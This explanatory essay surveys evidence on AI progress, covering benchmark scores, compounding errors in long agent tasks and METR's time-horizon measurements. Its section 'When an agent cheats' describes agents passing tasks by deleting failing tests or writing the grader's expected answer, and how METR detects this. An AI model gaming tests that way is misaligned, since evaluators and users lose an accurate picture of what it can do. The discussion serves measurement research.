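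On the whole, flat benchmark scores do not mean that AI progress is slowing. An analysis by Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had grown almost twice as fast in the previous two years as in the two years before that, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. Aigazine, a news site that covered the analysis, gives the rates as 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 after.

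On a later page, Epoch AI measures progress from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, early versions of o1. It finds a steady gain of 14 points a year from then on. The latest relevant record in Epoch's data is GPT-6 Astra's score of 167, from September 2026. That is 17 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier, or a gain of about 16 points a year. On this scale, progress shows no sign of slowing.

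The same table helps to explain why well-informed people thought in late 2024 that progress was stalling. They were looking at models without the new reasoning training, which were indeed improving more slowly, by only 6 points a year. The best of these was GPT-4.5, which disappointed many users when it was released in February 2025 and scored 137.6. But o1, which had that training, had reached 142.7 ten weeks earlier.

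Even that line was less flat than its average suggests. It rose by 2.6 points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by 8.8 points in the nine and a half months to GPT-4.5. The uncertainty on each value is several points, so the speedup may be exaggerated. If it is real, something besides reasoning training was also making models better.

Short flat stretches are common in the index, and they have been poor guides to what came next. No model in Epoch's table beat GPT-4 for almost a year after its release in March 2023, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a record run at the top. The first model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, was ahead by 0.3 points. Scores also flattened in 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 in April, Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June, and two strong models released in July beat neither. By the end of July, the top score had barely moved for three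 months, and the change was well within the margin of error, but Astra ended this flat stretch five weeks later.

#### The hardest tests

Composite scores can hide a lot, so it is worth looking at the tests that people designed to be out of reach.

The rise from about 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath's top tier compares scores on two different sets of problems, 50 in the original version and 43 in the corrected one. If errors made 42% of the original problems unanswerable, and the best model of July 2025 would otherwise have solved those at the same rate as the rest, it would have scored about 9% instead of 5%. The correction would then leave almost 90 points of the rise unexplained.

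Smaller differences on this tier deserve more caution. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% for Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5, both on Epoch's standard scaffold. On 43 problems, a 13-point gap is five or six answers and has a standard error of around 8 points, so the lead could be partly luck. According to the same article, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, and the rise from there to 88% is too large for luck to plausibly explain.

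In ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the ARC-AGI series, an agent enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. It has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's paper on it, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with another, called the Provider Adapter. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it gets too long. With reasoning effort set to "high" for both, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%, so changing only the software around the model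 raised the score by 45 points.

Effort also mattered, but only with the standard scaffold, where Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98% and 100% at every setting from medium upwards. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 for the 62.7% run, because an agent that needs fewer moves makes fewer calls to the model.

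Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, stresses that the top score depended on the scaffold, and adds that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after launch. The 62.7% score is the one to compare with earlier scores when judging how fast models improve, because ARC Prize treats the standard scaffold as the like-for-like comparison. But the title slightly overstates the case, since the adapter let the model keep its own earlier thinking and contains no solutions to the games. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what the whole agent can do. By either measure, scores on the test rose from almost zero to well over half in six months, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 have also risen far above their near-zero start.

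The way testers handle refusals can also change scores. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering some requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers could either count a refusal as a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. In one composite index, the older model answered about 8% of tasks. If Fable could have solved all of those tasks, counting them as failures would lower its score by about eight points, which is more than many new releases gain.

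#### Where models still struggle, and the newest releases

Models still do badly on some tests, so progress may really have stopped in particular skills. In July 2026 Epoch introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems get better at a hard task through repeated attempts. Its newsletter reported that they struggle to learn from experience, which is close to what the sceptics of 2025 said was missing. Low scores on one new test can't show that the skill is stuck, because they haven't been tracked for long, and the first scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 also looked hopeless. If scores on several good tests of learning from experience stayed low through a year of new models, the sceptics would have a much stronger case than MMLU gave them.

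Two releases from November 2026 show how hard it has become to judge progress from scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements such as solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and producing a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Experts can examine each claim, but the achievements don't come from a fixed set of tasks, so they don't show whether the rate of improvement has changed.

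OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later and did publish comparisons. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the company puts it 5.2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. The exam has only 122 tasks, so chance could account for a good part of that gap. In the same comparison, the new model cost less than a third as much to run as the old one. A chart of scores would show a small gain after ten weeks but leave out the fall in cost, which may well matter more to a company with thousands of such assignments.

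## How can a small gain in a model become a large gain in an agent?

A model has one chance to make a mistake on an exam question, but may have hundreds when it works as an agent on a long job. If the model becomes slightly less likely to make a mistake at each step, the agent may be able to finish much longer jobs, even if the model's exam score rises by less than a point.

Suppose an agent needs n steps to repair the login fault. Each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened at the earlier ones, and a single failure ruins the job. The agent then finishes with probability pⁿ. To find the length of job that it finishes half the time, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and solve for n:

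n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step | Steps it completes half the time | Steps it completes 80% of the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |

A gain of only 0.9 points, from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step, cuts errors to a tenth and lets the model complete a job ten times as long. When errors are rare, the length of job a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. Each doubling therefore takes a smaller gain in accuracy, from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to about 99.88%. A chart of accuracy per step would flatten while the length of job grew exponentially, which is the illusion that the title of the paper by Sinha and colleagues refers to.

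The effect is weak when a model often fails at single steps. Raising its accuracy per step from 50% to 60% lengthens the job it can complete half the time from one step to 1.4. Pessimists have also used the formula. Sinha and colleagues took their assumptions from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If a user needs the job to succeed 99% of the time, even a model that gets 99.9% of steps right can only handle jobs of up to ten steps.

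An exam score can't simply be used as p in the formula. With MMLU scores as p, the rise from 86.4% to 90.2% would lengthen the jobs an agent can do from about five steps to seven, but real jobs don't consist of MMLU questions. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one, and experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions.

### A long sum

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan them or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan. They designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list that pairs five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

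The researchers tested seven open models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even when both almost always got the first turn right.

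The formula overestimated these models because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the team rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The team calls this effect of errors self-conditioning, and suggests that a model trained to continue text with likely text will follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy over a long, error-free record, but their own errors still made them less accurate.

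Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Their reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers, which may have helped.

The team also tested how many additions leading models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If each addition is an independent step, Claude got 99.95% of them right and GPT-5 got 99.99%. That difference of about 0.04 points let GPT-5 complete a task five times as long. On a test of 1,000 single additions, Claude would make about one error every two tests and GPT-5 about one every ten, so both would score about 100%.

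This is good evidence that a benchmark of short questions can miss a large difference between models. It is weaker evidence about agents, because a list of numbers can be added in any order or split into groups, which isn't possible when each step depends on the last. Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on their task necessary for long real-world jobs, but not sufficient.

Later studies suggest that a single error rate is too simple. In Serval (2026), *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, models from the same Qwen3 family had to recognise records they had already seen, process each new input and keep a count. Only recognition got worse as the task went on. The count had no errors until Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, and then it failed in every run. An agent can therefore be reliable at one part of a job and unreliable at another, and the weakest part may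 change with what the scaffold puts in the model's context.

The basic pattern also appears in other data. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted several curves to 10,664 attempts at tasks of different lengths. The formula's curve, in which each extra step cuts the chance of success by the same proportion, fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success typically stayed near perfect up to some length and then collapsed. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model.

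### Half-lives

Real jobs don't divide neatly into equal steps. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied the compounding model to METR's results, with human minutes in place of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute of work that the task would take a person.

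An agent of this kind has a half-life, the length of job it completes half the time. If its half-life is one day, it completes a quarter of all two-day jobs, because it has to succeed on both days. Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

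Under the model, the task that an agent completes half the time should be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or 3.1, times as long as the task it completes 80% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the two lengths were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found ratios of four to six across the models METR tested. On METR's original set of tasks, the lengths for Claude Opus 4.5 were later measured at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11.

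Part of that gap may be an artefact. METR (2026) wrote in a January note that its error bars have usually spanned a factor of two in each direction and are wider for Opus 4.5, whose range began at 1 hour 49 minutes. If the model's 50% figure were that low and its 80% figure stayed the same, the ratio would be four. In March, METR (2026) also reported that a setting in its calculations had raised the 50% figures of strong models and lowered 80% figures in general, which would exaggerate the ratio. Still, for the true ratio to be 3.1, errors of this kind would have to raise the measured ratio for one model after another.

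### Hard tasks and careless slips

A simple explanation is that some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 18 hours on the 60% of tasks that are routine for it, and 30 minutes on the 40% that are unfamiliar. Within each task, its risk of failure is constant, as Ord proposed. This agent would complete half of all tasks that take a person 4 hours 46 minutes, and 80% of those that take 28 minutes, which almost matches METR's figures for Opus 4.5.

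I chose the shares and half-lives to fit.

The numbers are invented, and many other mixtures would also match, but the example shows that a ratio near 11 can arise without anything odd happening while the agent works. At 4 hours 46 minutes, the agent completes 83% of the routine tasks and almost none of the unfamiliar ones. Its 50% success rate is an average over both kinds of task, so it doesn't give the agent's chances on any particular one.

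METR's data contain signs of such a mixture. METR usually runs each agent on the same task several times. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of these sets. They calculated that the share would be about 60% if the attempts were independent and a task's length determined the agent's chance of success. They also found that tasks taking a person from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so the time a task takes a person is a rough substitute for the number of steps.

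Failure on every attempt suggests a missing ability more than a careless slip. An agent that mistypes a file name once in a hundred attempts will probably succeed if it tries again, but one that doesn't understand how the website's second login service works will probably fail every time, and reducing its typing errors won't help.

This limits the effect of a small gain in reliability. Suppose developers halve the agent's risk on routine tasks only. The length of task it can complete with 50% success doubles, from 4 hours 46 minutes to about 9 and a half hours. The length it can complete with 80% success rises by about one minute, because unfamiliar tasks still cause most of the failures at that length. A user who needs reliable results on mixed work will therefore hardly notice the improvement, even though the 50% figure has doubled.

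Researchers also disagree about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure per minute change over time. The risk fell for every model, but faster for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant half-life, which assumes that the risk stays the same. Ord warned in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that two curves that fit the data about equally well can give very different estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. In this case, the estimates differed by a factor of twenty.

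But the mixture of routine and unfamiliar tasks would produce the same falling curve even if the agent's risk never changed within a task. Nearly all the successes on longer tasks are routine ones, so the agent's risk appears to fall over time. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that even a risk that rises during each task can produce a curve like METR's, so the curve alone can't show whether the risk falls within a task.

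If an agent's risk of failure is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. For the leading models in METR's newer data, Zhao's median estimate implies that two successes were only as hard as one success on a task about 1.4 times as long. Doubling a task's length therefore reduced these agents' chance of success more than requiring them to succeed twice. Their errors may compound as they work, or longer tasks may be harder in ways that the time people take doesn't capture. This evidence is tentative because the difference is no longer statistically clear in the newer data when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people on, and because AI assistants did much of the mathematics in this single-author preprint.

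### Catching mistakes

The formula treats every error as fatal, but a competent engineer fixes most of their errors. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs nine in ten of those errors before they do any damage. Only 0.1% of its steps then cause a failure, so it has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, up from 69 without repairs. To get the same gain without repairs, the model would have to make one-tenth as many errors.

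Checking can also do harm. If the same agent wrongly "corrects" one good step in every 200, and each such error ruins the job, the length drops from 693 steps to about 116. Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning.

Errors are easiest to catch when something outside the model reveals them. With the login fault, the agent can see from a failing test that its repair locks out some customers. If an agent analyses sales using the wrong column of a spreadsheet, no error message appears. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how such mistakes persist in an agent's notes, code and intermediate tables, which later steps reuse as if they were correct. The final report can be consistent and still wrong. An agent that misunderstood the request at the start is also likely to misunderstand it when checking the result.

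Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read records of failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the later model adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating a failed action. Agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption but not an established law. It says that agents tend either to do fine or to go badly off course, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

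### Better results from the same model

Letting a model do more computation when it is used can produce some of these gains without new training. On the long sum, models completed many more additions in a single turn when they could write out their working than when they had to answer at once. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could manage only a handful. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100, but that difference also reflects extra training.

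An agent can also gain by making several attempts and keeping the best. If it succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed 87.5% of the time. For the agent in the example above, three attempts at tasks of 4 hours 46 minutes would raise the success rate from 50% to only 60%, because it would complete nearly all the routine tasks but still fail nearly all the unfamiliar ones. Even that gain requires a way to tell which attempt succeeded. Without one, an agent can take a majority vote among its answers, but Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely lengthened the sums that models could complete.

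The scaffold can also help by controlling what the model sees. When Sinha and colleagues removed earlier turns from the text, models that answered without reasoning were less likely to repeat their own errors. This works for a running sum, where the model needs only the latest total, but an engineer's agent that loses its record of the repairs it has tried may try them again. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) proposes a scaffold that keeps a separate record of what the task requires, what the agent has done and what it has found, with an independent audit of each change to the record.

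Giving a model more text doesn't always help. In Serval's experiment, a list of the codes the model had already seen reduced its recognition errors but didn't eliminate them. But when Serval repeated the rules before each step, recognition errors appeared in every run within 25 steps.

The 45-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that scaffolds still matter for the models of late 2026. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests something closer to a chain of steps, because models write code for 3D worlds in which each event has to set off the next. On one set of these tasks, Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps. It declined more gradually when the model ran in Claude Code, but at 13 steps it was still only about a fifth of the score on short chains. GPT-6 Astra's score declined by a similar amount on its own and held up best of all in Codex CLI,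 OpenAI's scaffold for programming, though it still fell as the chains grew longer.

### How much of the reply this supports

The mathematics supports the reply most strongly when a job takes hundreds of steps, models already get almost every step right, and their remaining errors are slips. It supports the reply only weakly when scores have stalled because models lack an ability. A task that needs that ability will keep failing, however reliable the other steps become.

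Only measurement can show whether agents have improved. The formula converts a success rate per step into a length of task, but exams don't measure that rate, and a small error in estimating it produces a large error in the predicted length. If the true rate is 99.5% and someone assumes 99.9%, the predicted length will be five times the true one.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would measure how well an agent does each part of a job, use this to predict how often it should complete the whole job, and compare the prediction with its actual completion rate. An agent that does worse than predicted may be losing information or building on its own errors, while one that does better may be correcting its errors.

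The results of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) show why benchmarks also need to measure whole tasks. The benchmark gives agents up to three hours per task and awards credit for partial progress. Several mid-ranking models earned much more partial credit than their share of completed tasks would suggest. Compounding errors could explain this. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of 20 parts right, and its errors are independent, it will complete all 20 only 12% of the time. Raising that 90% to 98% would let it complete 67% of the tasks. But if the agent always fails at the same two parts, getting better at the other 18 would not let it complete any tasks.

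## How fast have agents improved on long tasks?

Agents have improved quickly at long programming tasks that a computer can grade. The main evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizons in earlier sections. In 2023, GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about four minutes. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks that take about 16 hours. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the second is at the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure. METR's newest results, from November 2026, show that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

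### How METR arrives at a time horizon

Models master a benchmark so soon after it appears that nobody can draw a long trend from it, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes this as the problem METR set out to solve. METR put easy and hard tests on the same scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person. It could then combine 66 tiny programming steps that take 1 to 30 seconds each with problems that take an expert a whole day.

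METR first hires engineers to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Suppose one task is to fix the login fault. Three engineers fix it, in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and a fourth gives up. METR leaves out the failed attempt and takes the geometric mean of the other three times by multiplying them together and taking the cube root. The result is 60 minutes, so METR counts the login fault as a one-hour task.

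Next, METR's staff choose a scaffold for the agent and use a small practice set of tasks to fix faults in the setup, so that a broken tool doesn't count against the model. They then run the agent six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process.

The third step is to fit a curve to the results. As Nguyen and Fithian set it out, METR's original formula is

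ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and α and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each agent. The expression p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. Whenever a task's length doubles, log₂ t rises by one, and the odds shrink by the same factor. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families, so that a dozen variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

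For an agent that has even odds on a one-hour task, and whose odds halve with each doubling of length, the curve gives these chances:

| Length of task for a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

Finally, METR finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. This agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

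A one-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works by itself. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary between tasks near the 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

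METR also doesn't count work as a long task if people could easily split it up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as one-hour tasks. The long sums that Sinha and colleagues used would not qualify either. A typical long task for METR is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

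### The estimates so far

In the original paper of March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best public model, had a time horizon of about an hour. By January 2026 the leading models could do most of the paper's tasks, and METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. METR generally revised or removed tasks because the description was confusing, the grading had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

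| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
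| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | about 16 hours or more | at the limit of the tasks |

The first five estimates date from January, before METR corrected a statistical setting that had inflated the estimates for strong models. Lee reported the Opus 4.6 estimate in April. METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported the model's result as roughly 16 hours and included METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

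The new long tasks narrowed the margins of error for a while. The top of the range for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimate on the old set of tasks and 2.3 times on the new set. But three months later, the top of the range for Opus 4.6 was more than five times its estimate. According to Lee, METR's staff urged people on Twitter not to rely too heavily on the latest results, and one of them, David Rein, insisted that it was no exaggeration to call them "extremely noisy".

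### How fast is the growth?

METR describes the trend by how long the horizon of the best models takes to double. This doubling time depends on the start date and on which tasks are included.

| Starting year | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
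| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The second column shows that growth had already sped up on the original tasks. The third shows how much the choice of tasks matters, because the models were largely the same for both sets of tasks. With the new tasks, METR's estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of the older GPT-4 and rose by 55% for the newer GPT-5, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and it concedes that it never had rigid rules for choosing them.

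Lee pointed out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. He thought nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The evidence for faster growth is stronger over a longer period. The horizon grew from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in a little over 11 months, doubling about every 3.2 months. The doubling time is 4.9 months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, and 1.9 months if it is 66 hours.

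All of these doubling times are shorter than the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025. Growth would have stayed at that earlier pace only if METR also underrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by as much as its confidence interval allows. METR tests both models on many of the same tasks, so it is unlikely to have erred that far in opposite directions. Horizons probably grew faster in 2025 than in the years before, but how much faster is uncertain.

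Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, which complicates the comparison with earlier years. A model that could do the 3-minute tasks needed little further improvement to do the 30-minute ones, though on METR's chart this counts as more than three doublings. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is the same tenfold rise, but it was much harder. Models moved through most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably exaggerates how much they improved over those two years.

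Almost all the growth since then has been beyond the easy stretch, where difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian proposed better estimates for individual models but did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

### Why METR ran out of hard tasks

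To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. Without enough failures, the data don't constrain the upper end of the curve, so very different horizons fit about equally well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less and that METR had to build much longer ones.

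That same month, few tasks in the set were still too hard for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours. It reports that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. The five tasks it never solved were too few to show where its ability ended. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

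The 80% horizon is a better guide for models this strong, because it falls at lengths where METR still has plenty of tasks. Naam, a critic of the chart, reads it as about 4 hours for Mythos Preview. It was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it doubled four times in a little over a year. This matches the recent pace of the 50% horizon, although the 15-minute and 4-hour figures are not quite comparable because of METR's corrections and changes of task.

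The 80% figures have misled people too. When METR first tested Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the model's 50% horizon was the highest on record, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. Anyone who followed only the 80% figures at the end of 2025 would have seen a plateau, which lasted a few months at most. METR later found that the statistical setting it corrected in March had been lowering the 80% figures.

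Some evidence about longer tasks comes from individual projects. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions agents that wrote a web browser, wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), or ported a very large game. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people expected and better than the agents' time horizons would suggest. However, these jobs were extremely well specified. An agent writing a compiler can look up exactly what the compiler should do and test it on thousands of existing programs, which helps the agent catch its own mistakes. People also hear about projects that worked more often than those that failed, so these examples show that agents can sometimes complete jobs that would take a person weeks, but not how often.

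#### When an agent cheats

A strong agent can pass a task without doing it. On the login task, it might delete the failing test, or find the grading program and write the expected answer to a file. METR looks for such attempts using keyword searches, language models and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious cases and decide the score.

Their decisions can greatly change a model's time horizon. Suppose an agent passes half of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, but cheats in a third of those passes. If all the passes count, its 50% horizon is 16 hours. If reviewers count the cheating as failure, its success rate at that length falls to one in three, and a curve like the one in the table above would put its horizon at 8 hours.

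Neither score is clearly right. An agent that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting its pass as a success overstates its ability. But the agent might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat, and in that case counting a failure understates its ability. The best remedy is a task that the agent can't cheat on, which is one reason METR revised tasks in January.

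### Are the human times any good?

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticized METR's human data, arguing that its results relied on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". Published figures support his point about sample size. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of tasks it had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead. Human times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring recent models. METR says it timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest.

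METR describes the people it hires as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended leading universities. But they don't know the code they are working on, so METR concedes that its times are probably too long for an expert who does the same work every day. A company's own engineer might fix the login fault in 15 minutes because she wrote the page. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

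Such errors change the doubling time only if they affect some tasks more than others. If every time on the list is twice as long as it should be, the horizons of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are both doubled, but the number of doublings between them stays the same, and so does the doubling time. If METR has overestimated the times for only the longest tasks, the trend is too steep. For example, if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 6 hours instead of 12 and the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right, the doubling time between them would be 4.4 months instead of 3.2.

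In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this kind of error in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR's analysis treats each task's length as known, while this reanalysis carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two engineers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model listed at 12 hours could be at 5 or 28.

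Failed human attempts also affect the estimates. In the login example, METR dropped the engineer who gave up, although her failure is a sign that the task is harder than the 60-minute figure suggests. When ErnestScribbler accounted for such failures, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. METR may therefore have underrated agents by dropping failed attempts, but it overrates them by using people who don't know the code.

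ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, because METR has yet to supply the data. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, since better engineers would finish them sooner. METR's horizons for recent models would then be too low, and the true growth would be faster than its chart shows. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous blogger who says that AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis.

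Gary Marcus had a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He thought the whole exercise had a flawed premise, because METR measures how hard a task is for a machine by how long it takes a person. The two can differ. A person needs hours to copy out a long table that a computer copies in an instant, but recognises a friend's face in a fraction of a second, which computers could not do for decades. Marcus did praise the care that had gone into the tasks, which experts proposed, vetted and edited over several rounds. One task is to write software that matches payments from different time zones in different currencies, and its instructions run to 3,000 words.

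Human time works fairly well as a measure of how hard METR's own tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the agents' results and compared it with the human times. Longer tasks were generally harder, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty stayed flat. Marcus was therefore right that the scale is uneven, but it still separates easy tasks from hard ones. His criticism is stronger against people who apply the result to other kinds of work. He quotes a 2025 prediction that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks of over an hour, but METR had no measurements of such tasks to support it.

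### Is half the time good enough?

Marcus also questioned the 50% success threshold, since few employers would keep an engineer who failed at half of her tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Witkin accepted that it had grown at a similar rate, but pointed out that the tasks are much shorter. For Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is about 4 hours.

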